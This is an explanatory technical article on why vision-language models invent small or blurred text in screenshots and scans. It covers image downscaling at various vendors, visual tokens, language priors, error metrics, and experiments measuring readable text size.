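# Why vision-language models invent small text in screenshots and low-resolution images

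## How a vision-language model reads text, and what counts as inventing it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. People use VLMs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to transcribe scanned pages, pull figures out of receipts and operate software from screenshots. VLMs read clear print well, but when print is too small or blurred to make out, they sometimes supply text anyway, and nothing in the answer distinguishes it from text the model could see.

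Suppose an accounts clerk photographs a supplier's invoice in bad light. The invoice number is INV-2026-03952, but the last four digits are an unreadable smear in the photo. The clerk asks a VLM for the number and gets back INV-2026-04817. The prefix, year and length are right, but the number belongs to another invoice or to none at all. The correct answer was that the number begins with INV-2026-0 and the rest is illegible. Cases like this are common enough that He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, built a test set from identity cards, receipts and invoices with blurred or hidden characters.

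### From pixels to words

Software first resizes the photograph to dimensions the model accepts, and services differ in how far they shrink it. The model's vision encoder, a neural network that turns pixels into lists of numbers, then cuts the resized image into small squares called patches and computes a list of numbers for each one. A connecting layer usually merges neighbouring patches and converts the result into the form in which the language model takes in words. These units are called visual tokens, and they are the only information the language model gets from the picture.

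How much of the page goes into one token depends on the design. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, takes images of 896 by 896 pixels. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), its encoder cuts such an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. It then averages them down to a grid of 16 by 16. That leaves 256 visual tokens, each standing for a square 56 pixels on a side. Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, accepts images of varying size and uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which it merges in blocks of two by two:

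visual tokens = (height × width) / (16 × 16 × 4)

*VTCBench* (2025) calculates that this gives 784 tokens for the same 896 by 896 image, so each token covers a 32 by 32 pixel square.

The invoice, if it is an A4 page scanned at 300 pixels per inch, is roughly 2,480 pixels wide and 3,510 tall. A capital letter in 10-point type is about 30 pixels high on it. This is the cap height, the usual measure of text size in an image. If the software squeezes the whole page into 896 by 896 pixels for Gemma 3, the cap height drops below 8 pixels, and a single token covers a square tall enough for about four lines of print. The digits may survive, because a token's list of numbers is long and can hold a good deal about its square, but there isn't much room for the difference between a 3 and an 8.

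Other designs cut a large image into tiles before encoding it. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which each tile might measure 448 by 448 pixels and become 256 tokens. The encoder combines information from patches within a tile but not across tiles, so an invoice number that straddles two tiles reaches the language model as two separately encoded pieces.

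The language model is usually trained on a large amount of text before it is trained on any images. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model built on the existing Qwen3 language models. The first stage of joint training adjusted only the layer connecting the image encoder to the language model and left both of those frozen. The language model, which writes the answer, therefore has a strong bias toward likely text before it processes an image. This bias is called the language prior. Later stages train all the parts together on images and text, but the prior remains. It is useful, being a large part of why these models can cope with bad handwriting and faded ink.

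The answer comes out one text token at a time, a text token being a word or a fragment of one. Writing y₁, y₂, y₃ for the successive tokens, the probability of a whole answer is a product of steps:

P(answer | image, question) = P(y₁ | image, question) × P(y₂ | y₁, image, question) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, image, question) × …

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, often the most probable. The probabilities always add up to one, even when there is no evidence for any token. If the smear on the invoice favours no digit in particular, one digit can still get a slightly higher probability than the others, and once the software has picked it, it becomes part of the input for the next step. The model can also continue with "I cannot read this", but only if it gives those words enough probability relative to the digits. In *Reading or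 Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) make the general point that models that generate text this way may fall back on linguistic expectation when the visual evidence is weak.

### How traditional OCR differs

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts text in an image into machine-readable characters by any method, and VLMs now do a lot of it. Traditional OCR here means systems that recognise characters or lines directly with little or no language model, such as Tesseract, a widely used open-source program. Early systems separated the characters and matched each against hand-designed features. Later systems use neural networks, but Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) note in *When Low CER is Not Enough* that most still work in stages, with separate components for analysing the layout, finding the text and recognising it.

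Such a system stays close to the shapes on the page. Karamolegkou and colleagues observe that the recognition task constrains the length and alphabet of its output more tightly than it constrains a VLM's. When the shapes are bad, the output tends to be visibly bad too. A 2010 post on Ben Schmidt's blog, *how bad is internet archive ocr*, gives the example "iie to play tlic part if dionied in the jliajj". Some of the errors can be traced ("tlic" is surely "the", with the h read as two letters), and the line is obviously a bad transcription.

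Traditional systems also usually attach a confidence score to their output. In two of the formats that Tesseract's *Command Line Usage* documents, every word comes with its position on the page and a score out of 100. The Internet Archive keeps these scores for the books it scans, so anyone who works with the text can pick out the doubtful words (Wajer, 2020, *OCR at the Internet Archive with Tesseract and hOCR*). The scores help, but a wrong word can score as high as a correct one. In Tesseract's own sample output, a run with English language data misreads what is evidently the Portuguese "cão preguiçoso" (lazy dog) as "cdo preguigoso". The first wrong word scores 80 and the second 92, the same score as the correctly read "salta" and "sobre" on the same line.

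A VLM computes probabilities too, but an ordinary reply contains only the text. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, describe the result on degraded pages as "fluent yet incorrect text without signaling uncertainty". This is harder to catch than gibberish because people and programs both find errors by looking for oddness. A proofreader stops at "jliajj", and a dictionary check or a rule against strange runs of letters rejects it. A wrong invoice number such as INV-2026-04817 passes all of these checks, along with any rule that an invoice number must have a year and five digits. The only way to find the mistake is to go back to the image or the paper, which is the work that automatic transcription was meant to save. Karamolegkou and colleagues warn that unsupported substitutions can pass from there into search indexes and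 scholarly editions as if they were faithful copies.

The contrast is weaker for numbers than for words. A traditional system that misreads a 3 as an 8 also produces a plausible invoice number, and the only sign of the error is the confidence score, if it is low.

### Misreading, rewriting and confabulation

People often call any wrong output from a VLM a hallucination, which lumps together errors with different causes.

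Misreading is mistaking one character for another that looks like it. A model misreads a smudged 3 in an invoice number when it returns 8. Gardella and colleagues give the example of an "e" taken for a "c" in a degraded scan, which they class as a traditional recognition error because the shape on the page explains it.

Rewriting is replacing legible but unusual text with a more likely form. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, give the example of the typo "prbolem", which a VLM will often return as "problem" even though every letter is legible. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, written with accessible document conversion in mind, says that a model that quietly fixes a typo or a misspelled name "is not transcribing; it is editing". Many users would welcome such corrections, but not those who need to know exactly what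 the document contains.

A model confabulates when it presents specific text as if it had read it, but the pixels it received don't determine what the text is. In the clerk's invoice number, for example, the smear fit 4817 no better than thousands of other endings, and the model returned 4817 without comment.

Gardella and colleagues use "hallucination" for plausible text that either lacks direct visual evidence or contradicts it, which covers both confabulation and rewriting. Lee and colleagues separate confabulation, where the model fills a gap it cannot see, from rewriting, where it overrides evidence it can see. A sharper image may fix a misreading or a confabulation, but it is unlikely to stop a model from rewriting "prbolem", because that word was already sharp.

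By this definition, a confabulated answer can be correct. He and colleagues sort characters into legible ones, partly obscured ones that a person could still recognise, and unrecognisable ones. Their example is the word "Beautiful" with the "e" half hidden and the "ti" completely hidden. Under their rules, the model should report the "e" and leave a blank for the "ti". Any English speaker could fill that blank correctly, but they would be inferring the letters from the neighbouring ones, not reading them. This hardly matters for a common word, where the guess is nearly always right, but a guess at four hidden digits with nothing else to go on is right only once in 10,000 tries.

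The middle category is hard to define precisely because no sharp boundary separates a misreading from a guess. As a 3 becomes more damaged, it is at first still recognisable with effort, but at some point it becomes a mark that could equally be an 8. The cases that matter most for confabulation are well past that point.

### Error rates, abstention and calibration

Researchers usually score a transcription by its word error rate (WER). They line it up with the correct text and count the fewest changes that turn one into the other:

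WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted (missing) words, I the number of inserted (extra) words, and N the number of words in the correct text. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation using characters instead of words. Lower is better for both, and a transcription with enough extra text can score above 100%.

The line "Please quote invoice number INV-2026-03952 with your payment" has 8 words and 60 characters, counting spaces. Here are three imperfect transcriptions of it.

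| Transcription | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|
| Please quote invoice number INV-2026-04817 with your payment | 1/8 = 12.5% | 4/60 = 6.7% |
| Plcase quotc invoice nurnber INV-2026-03952 with your payment | 3/8 = 37.5% | 4/60 = 6.7% |
| Please quote invoice number INV-2026-0[illegible] with your payment | 1/8 = 12.5% | 11/60 = 18.3% |

The garbled version would annoy a reader but do the clerk no harm. The version with the invented number could lead the clerk to send money to the wrong place, yet its CER is the same and its WER is a third as high. On a full page of 400 words and 2,400 characters, with no other mistakes, the invented number would give a WER of 0.25% and a CER of 0.17%, which most people would consider excellent. Gardella and colleagues object to both measures because they count all errors equally, regardless of how each error affects the meaning.

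The version that marks the four missing digits as unreadable has the highest CER, because the scorer compares the marker's eleven characters with those digits. A scorer that removed such markers first would count four deletions, for a CER of 6.7%, which is no better than the invention's, so neither method rewards marking the digits as unreadable over inventing them.

That admission is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying that text is unreadable. A model can abstain on a whole question or, as here, on part of a string. Judging a model that abstains requires measuring both how often it answers and how often those answers are right, because a model that calls all text illegible never misreads anything.

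Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A model that attaches 90% confidence to a hundred readings is well calibrated at that level if about ninety are correct, and overconfident if only sixty are. Calibration describes a batch of answers, so it cannot establish that any single one is right. For example, a model that reads 70% of codes correctly and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no hint as to which codes it got wrong. Asking a VLM for a percentage also does not make the number a probability. Vohra and Xu (2026), who collected such numbers in *Know When to Zoom*, caution that they are the model's stated confidence and not calibrated probabilities.

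### Unreadable to whom?

Whether "I cannot read this" is the correct answer depends on the pixels that reached the model. The person asking usually has the original file open, can enlarge it, and sees a clear number, but the model may have a much smaller copy. In an example from Vohra and Xu, a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels is only about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude. If the model says the image doesn't show some detail of that car, the user may conclude that it is lazy or has poor eyesight, when it has correctly described the image it received. A confident answer about the same detail is suspect even if the detail is clear in the original.

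This makes some real cases hard to classify. In *My AI Read a Receipt Wrong*, the developer Robinson photographed a grocery receipt and got back a store name, a list of items and a total, none of which matched the receipt. A different model, given the same image moments later, got everything right. The first model may well have confabulated its answer, but the two systems could also have resized the file differently and so processed different pixels. If the first model received a legible copy and did not use it, better resolution would not have helped.

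The fairest check is to look for the text in the copy of the image the model received, at the size it received. This check is only approximate, because a page can look blurry to a person and still be readable to a model, as Clavié and Brand (2025) pointed out in *TIL*.

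## What happens to small text before the model sees it

How much a service shrinks an image and the letters in it depends on the service's size limits. Vohra and Xu compiled four vendors' limits in November 2026, used them to predict token counts, and compared the predictions with the counts the services reported. The two matched for every test image of a printed code that a service accepted, and the vendors' current documentation agrees with the compiled limits wherever it covers the same models.

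### Size limits at four vendors

Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, gives two limits for Claude. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 visual tokens. Older models accept 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. Vohra and Xu call these the native and the standard limit. Each token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, and partial squares count as whole ones:

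visual tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

The half-brackets mean rounding up. The software scales an image down to the largest size that meets both the pixel limit and the token limit. For an ordinary photo, the token limit is stricter. A 12-megapixel photo (4,000 by 3,000 pixels) reaches the model at 2,212 by 1,659 under the native limit and at 1,270 by 952 under the standard limit.

Google's *Media resolution* lists four levels for an image sent to Gemini 3 or Gemini 4: low (280 tokens), medium (560), high (1,120) and ultra high (2,240). The default is also 1,120 tokens. Vohra and Xu found that the tokens form a grid with the same proportions as the image, so at high, a 4:3 image becomes 38 by 28 tokens regardless of its size. Google doesn't publish how many pixels each token represents, so developers can't look up how tall a letter will be when it reaches the model. Google recommends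 ultra high for computer use (agents that operate software from screenshots), but developers have to select it themselves.

OpenAI's current default doesn't shrink a large image unless its dimensions are extreme. OpenAI counts patches of 32 by 32 pixels and rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 of them. For example, the 6,000 by 6,000 pixel picture in OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* needs 188 × 188 = 35,344 patches and produces an error, so the user at least knows that the model saw nothing. The "high" setting instead shrinks the image to at most 2,500 patches. OpenAI's guide describes these rules for GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't list GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol, the two smaller models that Vohra and Xu tested, but in their measurements both models behaved the same way.

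Some of OpenAI's older models shrink images far more. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI first fits the image into a 2,048 by 2,048 pixel square, then reduces its short side to 768 pixels. This resizing may explain part of the trouble reading images that older reports found in these models.

Among the models that shrink images by default, the open model Qwen3.8-27B has the highest limit. Its image processor allows 16,384 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels, or about 16.8 million pixels. Alibaba Cloud's *Visual understanding models* lists a similar maximum of 16 million pixels for most hosted Qwen models, with the same token size. Alibaba Cloud's *Text Generation and Visual Understanding* also gives 16 million for the newest ones. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can set a lower limit to save memory, so the model's name alone isn't enough to determine what image resolution the model received.

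Claude's computer-use tools are an exception. When an agent's software returns an oversized screenshot through them, Anthropic rejects it instead of shrinking it, so the developer's own program must resize screenshots before sending them. The letters end up just as small, but the developer can inspect the code that shrinks them.

### A label on a 4K screenshot

Take a screenshot from a 4K monitor, 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, with a button label whose capitals are 10 pixels high. Shrinking preserves proportions, so the calculation is short:

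received cap height = original cap height × (received width / original width)

Under Claude's native limit, the screenshot becomes 2,576 by 1,449 pixels, and the label shrinks to 10 × 2,576 / 3,840 = 6.7 pixels. Under the standard limit, a width of 1,568 pixels would still need 56 × 32 = 1,792 tokens, which is too many. The software instead shrinks the screenshot to 1,456 by 819 pixels, a size Anthropic lists for this case, and the label shrinks to 3.8 pixels.

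| Model and setting | Width the model receives | Cap height left |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, native limit | 2,576 | 6.7 |
| Claude, standard limit | 1,456 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high (same as default) | about 2,300 to 2,600 | about 6.0 to 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ultra high | about 3,100 to 3,400 | about 8.1 to 8.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 3,840 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 2,105 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o, default | 1,365 | 3.6 |
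| Qwen3.8-27B | 3,840 | 10 |

The Gemini rows are based on an estimate, explained below, that Vohra and Xu made using images of slightly different proportions. The other rows follow from the published or measured rules.

Scanned documents fare better because their print starts out larger. The A4 invoice from the previous section, scanned at 300 pixels per inch, has capitals about 30 pixels high. Resizing shrinks them to about 20 pixels under Claude's native limit and 11 under the standard one. The difficult images have small text in a large frame, such as a screenshot of a high-resolution screen or a photo of a whole shelf.

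### The eye exam

Whether 6.7 pixels is enough depends on the model. Vohra and Xu measured this with a test like an optometrist's letter chart. Each image shows a random five-character code in black on a small white label, against a plain grey background. The characters come from a set of 22 letters and digits that leaves out look-alikes such as O and 0. Because the code is random, the model can't use its language prior to fill in characters, and a blind guess gets all five right about once in five million tries. A thick red ring marks the label, so the model hardly has to search for it.

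The researchers printed the codes at ten sizes, from 4 to 128 pixels of cap height, on canvases of four sizes (1,024 by 768 pixels, 2,048 by 1,536, 4,096 by 3,072 and 8,000 by 6,000). With 20 codes for each combination, that makes 800 images per model and setting. They tested seven models, all at a low reasoning level. Each model had to return the code, state whether it could read it and give a confidence. Only an exact match counted as correct. When the researchers sent a tenth of the images a second time, the models returned the same code in 84% to 100% of cases.

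For each setting and canvas they then fitted an S-shaped curve (a logistic regression) to the share of codes read correctly. Writing h for the cap height in the original image:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln h))

Fitting the curve gives a and b. The readable size is the height at which the curve crosses 50%, h = e^(−a/b). A model misreads text of this size half the time, so it is too small for reliable transcription.

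| Model | Setting | 1,024 canvas | 2,048 canvas | 4,096 canvas | 8,000 canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | native | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| | standard | 4.4 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 24.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | native | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| | standard | 4.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | high | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| | ultra high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
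| | medium | 4.3 | 5.2 | 9.9 | 19.7 |
| | high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| | ultra high | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | default | 4 to 6 | 4.2 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| | high | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| | high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | default | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

All sizes are in pixels of the original image. Three cells give a range because the OpenAI models, at their default setting, also misread some large codes, and an S-shaped curve doesn't fit that pattern.

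On the smallest canvas, every model could read half the codes at a text size of 6 pixels or less. On the largest, most models needed text two to six times as large to do the same. Many of the curves jump from few correct readings to nearly all correct between one text size and the next. No model read any code that was, as the model received it, less than half that model's readable size. In that range, the models usually answered that they couldn't read the code.

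On the smallest canvas, which neither limit shrinks, the two Claude models needed letters 4.2 to 4.7 pixels high. The label on the 4K screenshot is large enough under the looser limit, at 6.7 pixels, but falls short under the stricter one, at 3.8. That shortfall is uncertain because the exam's smallest print was 4 pixels high, so results from the small canvas can't show how well a model reads anything smaller. Results from the larger canvases can, once corrected for the known shrinking. They suggest that Sonnet can read letters that are 3.1 to 3.5 pixels high when it receives them, and Haiku 3.9 to 4.4. At 3.8 pixels, Haiku would have roughly even odds of reading the label, and Sonnet somewhat better odds. But both are recent models, and the researchers applied the standard limit to them themselves. The older Claude models that actually run under that limit may well need larger letters, and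 a grey label on a coloured button is harder to read than black text on white.

Vohra and Xu also used the fits to predict how tall letters must be to be readable in a whole photo of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels. Letters would have to be 11 pixels high for Sonnet and 13 for Haiku. The height would be 13 for both Gemini models at their default, and 26 for Flash at its lowest level. For the OpenAI models it would be 14 to 16 at "high", which is used here because the default rejects the photo. The figure of 10 for Qwen is a loose estimate, because Qwen's results don't closely track how much the image is shrunk.

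### How much of the loss comes from shrinking

Larger canvases might be harder to read for reasons other than shrinking. We can check this with the OpenAI models because they accept the same file with or without shrinking. On the 4,096-pixel canvas, Luna reads half the codes at somewhere between 4 and 6 pixels when the service keeps the image at full size, but needs 10.2 pixels when the service shrinks it. Sol needs 8.5 pixels when the service shrinks the image. Each comparison uses the same model and picture, so the resizing must account for most of the difference.

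Vohra and Xu ran a more general test on all the settings. If the canvas affects legibility only through shrinking, a letter that covers the same fraction of a token should be equally easy to read whichever canvas it started on. To pass, text size in tokens had to predict the readings better than size in original pixels, by at least 10 points of AIC, a standard score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The readable sizes in tokens also had to agree within 25% across canvases.

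Tokens were the better measure wherever a service shrinks images, by 39 to 358 points. Only Haiku (at both limits) and Luna at "high" also met the 25% condition. Sonnet and Sol came close, with the largest readable size 25% to 40% above the smallest. The difference between passing and nearly passing deserves little weight, because some results depend on a technical choice in fitting the curves. Haiku under the native limit and Sol at "high" each passed under some of the choices the researchers tried and failed under others, while Sonnet failed under all of them.

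Claude's two limits allow another check. On the two largest canvases, the native limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the standard limit, so the readable size under the standard limit should be 1.74 times as large. On the 8,000-pixel canvas, the ratio was close to this prediction, at 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the 4,096-pixel canvas, it was only about 1.55 for both. Shrinking therefore explains much of what Claude can and cannot read, but not all of the variation.

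Gemini clearly fails the token test. At "high", Flash could read letters as small as 0.15 of a token tall on the smallest canvas and 0.06 on the largest. This seems to be because Gemini's tokens don't cover a fixed number of pixels. The grid is 38 tokens wide in both cases, so one token spans about 27 pixels of the small canvas and 210 of the large one. If the service reduced each token's area to the same small amount of detail, text on the large canvas would have been much harder to read than it was.

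A different rule fits Flash better. It behaves as if the service shrinks larger images to a fixed long side, which depends on the chosen level, and leaves smaller images alone. Vohra and Xu estimated that long side by assuming that the smallest canvas is not shrunk at ultra high, then calculating how much shrinking would explain the readable sizes on the others. They got about 1,300 pixels for low, 1,700 for medium, 2,300 to 2,600 for high, and 3,100 to 3,400 for ultra high. These estimates may be too large because they rest on a readable size of 4.2 pixels, which is close to the exam's 4-pixel floor. Flash-Lite gives similar values on the large canvases but reads slightly worse than the rule predicts on the small ones.

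Shrinking can't explain why Qwen's readable size grew from 5.4 pixels to 6.2 and then to 9.0 across the three smaller canvases, because its host passes them on at full size. One possibility is that the code is harder to pick out in a larger image. The 4,096-pixel canvas becomes 12,288 tokens, 16 times as many as the smallest canvas, and nearly all of them are blank grey. The exam can't confirm this explanation, but other experiments show that the amount of material in one image matters.

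### Tokens per object and work per call

Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, separate two causes of failure that a user can estimate in advance. One is how many visual tokens an object spans (S), and the other is how much a single call to the model must search and report (L). They sent about 187,000 requests to 12 models, asking them to find every instance of a given symbol in an image, such as a type of socket in a building plan, and return its position.

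S is the object's size as received, in units of one token:

S = m × s / t

Here m is the square root of the object's width times its height in the original image, s is the scale after all resizing, and t is the width of a token in pixels. One of their architectural drawings measures 11,236 by 7,698 pixels. Fitting the whole drawing within a limit of 2,500 tokens, each 32 pixels wide, shrinks its 74-pixel symbols to about 13 pixels, so S is 0.40.

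In a test of how S affects the results, Gemini 3.8 received the same images at three token budgets. It found 44% of the 8-pixel-wide targets at the smallest budget, 54% at the middle one and 71% at the largest. The value of S at which a model found half the targets ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28 across the models.

Raising S is expensive, because tokens cover an area. To show a whole image of width W and height H at a chosen S takes at least

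(W × H / m²) × S²

tokens. The drawing above needs roughly 35,000 of them to bring each symbol to S = 1.5, against the 2,500 available. Doubling a token budget enlarges each object by at most 41%. This is why a higher limit helps less than its number suggests, and why an image can always be too large to send whole, however good the model.

The amount of work in a call has a separate effect. With the canvas, tokens and object size held constant, the open model Qwen3-VL found both targets when there were two, but only 22% of them when there were 96. When Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles of a drawing into a single request to GPT-5.6, without shrinking the symbols, the share of targets it found fell from 77% to 47%. Half of these requests contained no more than four targets, so the difficulty seems to have come from having more to search as well as more to report. A dense screenshot similarly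 requires the model to search dozens of labels before it can read the right one.

Both limits are easing. Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4 both receive about 1,090 tokens per image, but the S needed to find 90% of targets, with 90% of answers correct, fell from 0.76 to 0.29 with Gemini 4. GPT-6.1 handled 324 targets in one call. Findings about what VLMs can't see therefore go out of date even when a vendor doesn't change its image limit.

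Applying this to text requires two caveats. First, finding every copy of a symbol among look-alikes is a different task from reading a marked code, so the thresholds for one don't apply to the other. Second, S is calculated as if every Gemini token carried the same amount of detail, but Vohra and Xu found that a Gemini token carries more detail on a large image than on a small one, so S probably understates how much detail reaches Gemini.

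More pixels can also make results worse. GPT-5.6 had an F1 score, which combines recall and precision, of 0.89 on drawings at 1,600 pixels. When Shi and colleagues sent the same drawings in full through its high-resolution mode, F1 fell to 0.33, even though each symbol had more tokens. They found such reversals only in OpenAI models that received larger images than usual. The large codes misread at OpenAI's default setting in the eye exam may be a related problem, but neither team established a cause.

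### What the model can lose at full size

*The Last Visible Pixel* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) tests models on small details in images of 448 by 448 pixels, which the major services have no reason to shrink. Its benchmark, FineSightBench, contains letters, shapes and objects between 4 and 48 pixels in size. Some questions require the model only to recognise a target, while others require it to count several targets, put them in order or describe their relative positions.

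Recognition improved with size up to about 12 pixels and then levelled off. The eye exam's figure of 4 to 6 pixels is lower partly because it is the size at which half the answers are right, not the size at which accuracy stops improving. By the eye exam's standard, the label that reaches Claude at 6.7 pixels is readable, but only slightly above the threshold. Counting and ordering remained poor even for larger targets, so a model may recognise every digit in a small table and still get the number of rows wrong. A sharper image would not necessarily fix that.

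Models can read text smaller than a patch. The open models that Li and colleagues survey use patches 12 to 16 pixels wide, but in the eye exam, models read letters a third of that height. They can do this because the encoder receives all the pixels in a patch and can pick up patterns inside it. Li and colleagues point out that, in theory, the smallest detail it could pick up is a single pixel.

Merging patches into tokens doesn't have to destroy small text either. According to *Qwen3.8-27B Vision*, by the developer immanuelpeter, that model's merging layer joins four neighbouring patches, each a list of 1,152 numbers, into one list of 4,608, which a small trained network converts into a token of 5,120 numbers. The token represents a 32 by 32 pixel square, which contains only 3,072 colour values, so it has room for all of them. Gemma 3 averages 16 patches into one token, which can blur the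 differences between them. Tokens that cover a much larger area can still work, though. If the estimates for Gemini Flash are right, each of its tokens covers a square 60 to 70 pixels wide, so a whole code in the smallest readable print would fit inside one.

An encoder may not preserve fine detail even when its tokens have room for it. In *How Well Can Vision Language Models See Image Details?*, Gou, Felemban and colleagues (2024) trained VLMs to report exact pixel values. The models used CLIP, a common type of encoder that learns by matching pictures to captions. Predictions were poor when the encoder was frozen and only the language model and the connecting layer were trained, but became much more accurate when the encoder was trained too. Captions rarely depend on the exact shape of a small letter, so learning to match them does little to make the encoder preserve that shape. In newer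 models such as Qwen3-VL, the encoder is trained together with the rest of the model.

The position of the boundaries between patches or tiles can also affect accuracy. Vohra and Xu cite two 2026 studies on this. Schild and de Melo found in *Can't Find Waldo* that enlarging or padding an image can make open models less accurate, even though its content stays the same. Lin and colleagues found in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* that small changes in size can alter how software tiles an image and turn correct answers into wrong ones. Cropping a screenshot slightly differently may therefore change how a model reads a label, even if the label is just as legible.

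Compression can blur small text before any of these steps, even in an image well within every size limit. JPEG files save space by discarding fine variation, which visibly degrades the sharp edges of small letters. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read, especially after several rounds, such as when someone saves a screenshot as a JPEG and a messaging app compresses it again. It advises inspecting the actual images that go to the model.

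## How likely words override or replace what is on the page

Even when small print survives resizing, the text a model returns also depends on its language prior. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the correct way to combine the prior with the pixels:

P(text | image) ∝ P(image | text) × P(text)

P(text) is how likely the text was before any evidence from the image. P(image | text) is how probable these pixels would be if the page said that text. The rule multiplies the two for every candidate text, then rescales the products so that they add up to one (∝ means "is proportional to"). A VLM produces P(text | image) directly, token by token, without calculating the two factors separately, so Bayes' rule is only a standard for judging its behaviour.

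### "prbolem" and "problem"

The typo "prbolem" differs from "problem" only in the order of the b and the o. Suppose that, in its sentence, the correct spelling is 100,000 times as likely as the typo before anyone looks at the image. In a sharp scan, the tall stroke of the b clearly stands before the round o. Such pixels might be ten million times as probable if the page says "prbolem" as they would be if it says "problem". These numbers are invented, but real cases follow the same arithmetic:

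odds for "prbolem" = 10,000,000 × (1 / 100,000) = 100 to 1

Blur leaves the prior alone and shrinks the other factor, because both spellings start to explain the pixels about equally well.

| Image | How much better "prbolem" explains the pixels | Prior odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 10,000,000 times | 100,000 to 1 for "problem" | 100 to 1 for "prbolem" |
| Blurred | 1,000 times | 100,000 to 1 for "problem" | 100 to 1 for "problem" |
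| Illegible | no better | 100,000 to 1 for "problem" | 100,000 to 1 for "problem" |

In the blurred case, the typo is still a thousand times more likely than "problem" to produce these pixels, but "problem" is the better answer because most blurred words that look like this are "problem". It is wrong only on the rare page that does contain the typo.

With the sharp scan, in which every letter is clear, a reader who applies the rule correctly keeps the typo. In powers of ten, the pixels contribute 7 and the prior −5, for a total of +2 in favor of the typo. A model that returns "problem" must be giving the prior too much weight or the pixels too little. For example, if it gave the pixels only 60% of their proper weight, the total would be 4.2 − 5 = −0.8, or odds of about 6 to 1 for "problem".

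### Strings with no likely form

The language prior helps much less with the last four digits of an invoice number. Nothing about English or invoices makes 3952 a likelier ending than 4817, so if the blurred image fits every ending equally well, each has a probability of 1 in 10,000 by Bayes' rule.

Decoding still produces a single string because slight, accidental preferences determine each digit. If each digit is one token and the most likely digit has a probability of 12% at each of four steps, software that always picks the most probable token will return an ending to which the model gave a probability of 0.12⁴, or about 1 in 4,800. Getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that it is correct, since the same slight preferences can produce the same digits again.

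For an invoice number, the prior mostly supplies the format. After "INV-2026-0", it makes four more digits very likely but gives little indication of which four, so the invented number has the right length and no stray letters. The prior helps more with a smudged "problem", because it favours one particular word that is usually right.

### Testing the account on conflicting evidence

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tested whether VLMs add up evidence this way. They gave four open models an image and a text passage that supported different answers to the same question. In one example, the invoice number is 100001 in a scanned document and 52479 in the passage. The 2,765 examples included scanned documents, everyday photos and other real-world scenes. The researchers combined six levels of image blur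 with six levels of damage to the passage, replacing anywhere from none to all of its words with random ones.

They measured each model's preference as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the passage's answer divided by that of the image's answer. Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

preference = β_T × passage evidence + β_V × image evidence + prior preference

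The prior preference is what the model favours when it gets only the question. The passage evidence is how far that preference shifts when the model also gets the passage, and the image evidence is the corresponding shift for the image. The two weights, β_T and β_V, would both be 1 in an unbiased observer.

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was damaged, then predicted the preferences for new examples where both were. The predictions accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in Gemma 3. Fixing both weights at 1 accounted for 14 to 32 percentage points less, and following whichever source gave the model more confidence on its own accounted for 22 to 35 points less. The fitted weights also worked almost as well on images with blacked-out pixels and passages with vaguer wording. VLMs therefore seem to blend evidence roughly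 as Bayes' rule requires, with a stable bias for each model and type of image.

Documents were the most sensitive to blur. Qwen3.5-4B favored the image's answer when the document was clean, but a blur of just 2 pixels switched it to the passage's answer. The print was already small because the researchers had shrunk the pages to about a quarter of their original width and height. The image and passage evidence were also nearly equal on clean documents, averaging 2.48 and 2.36 after weighting, so even a small loss of detail could switch the answer.

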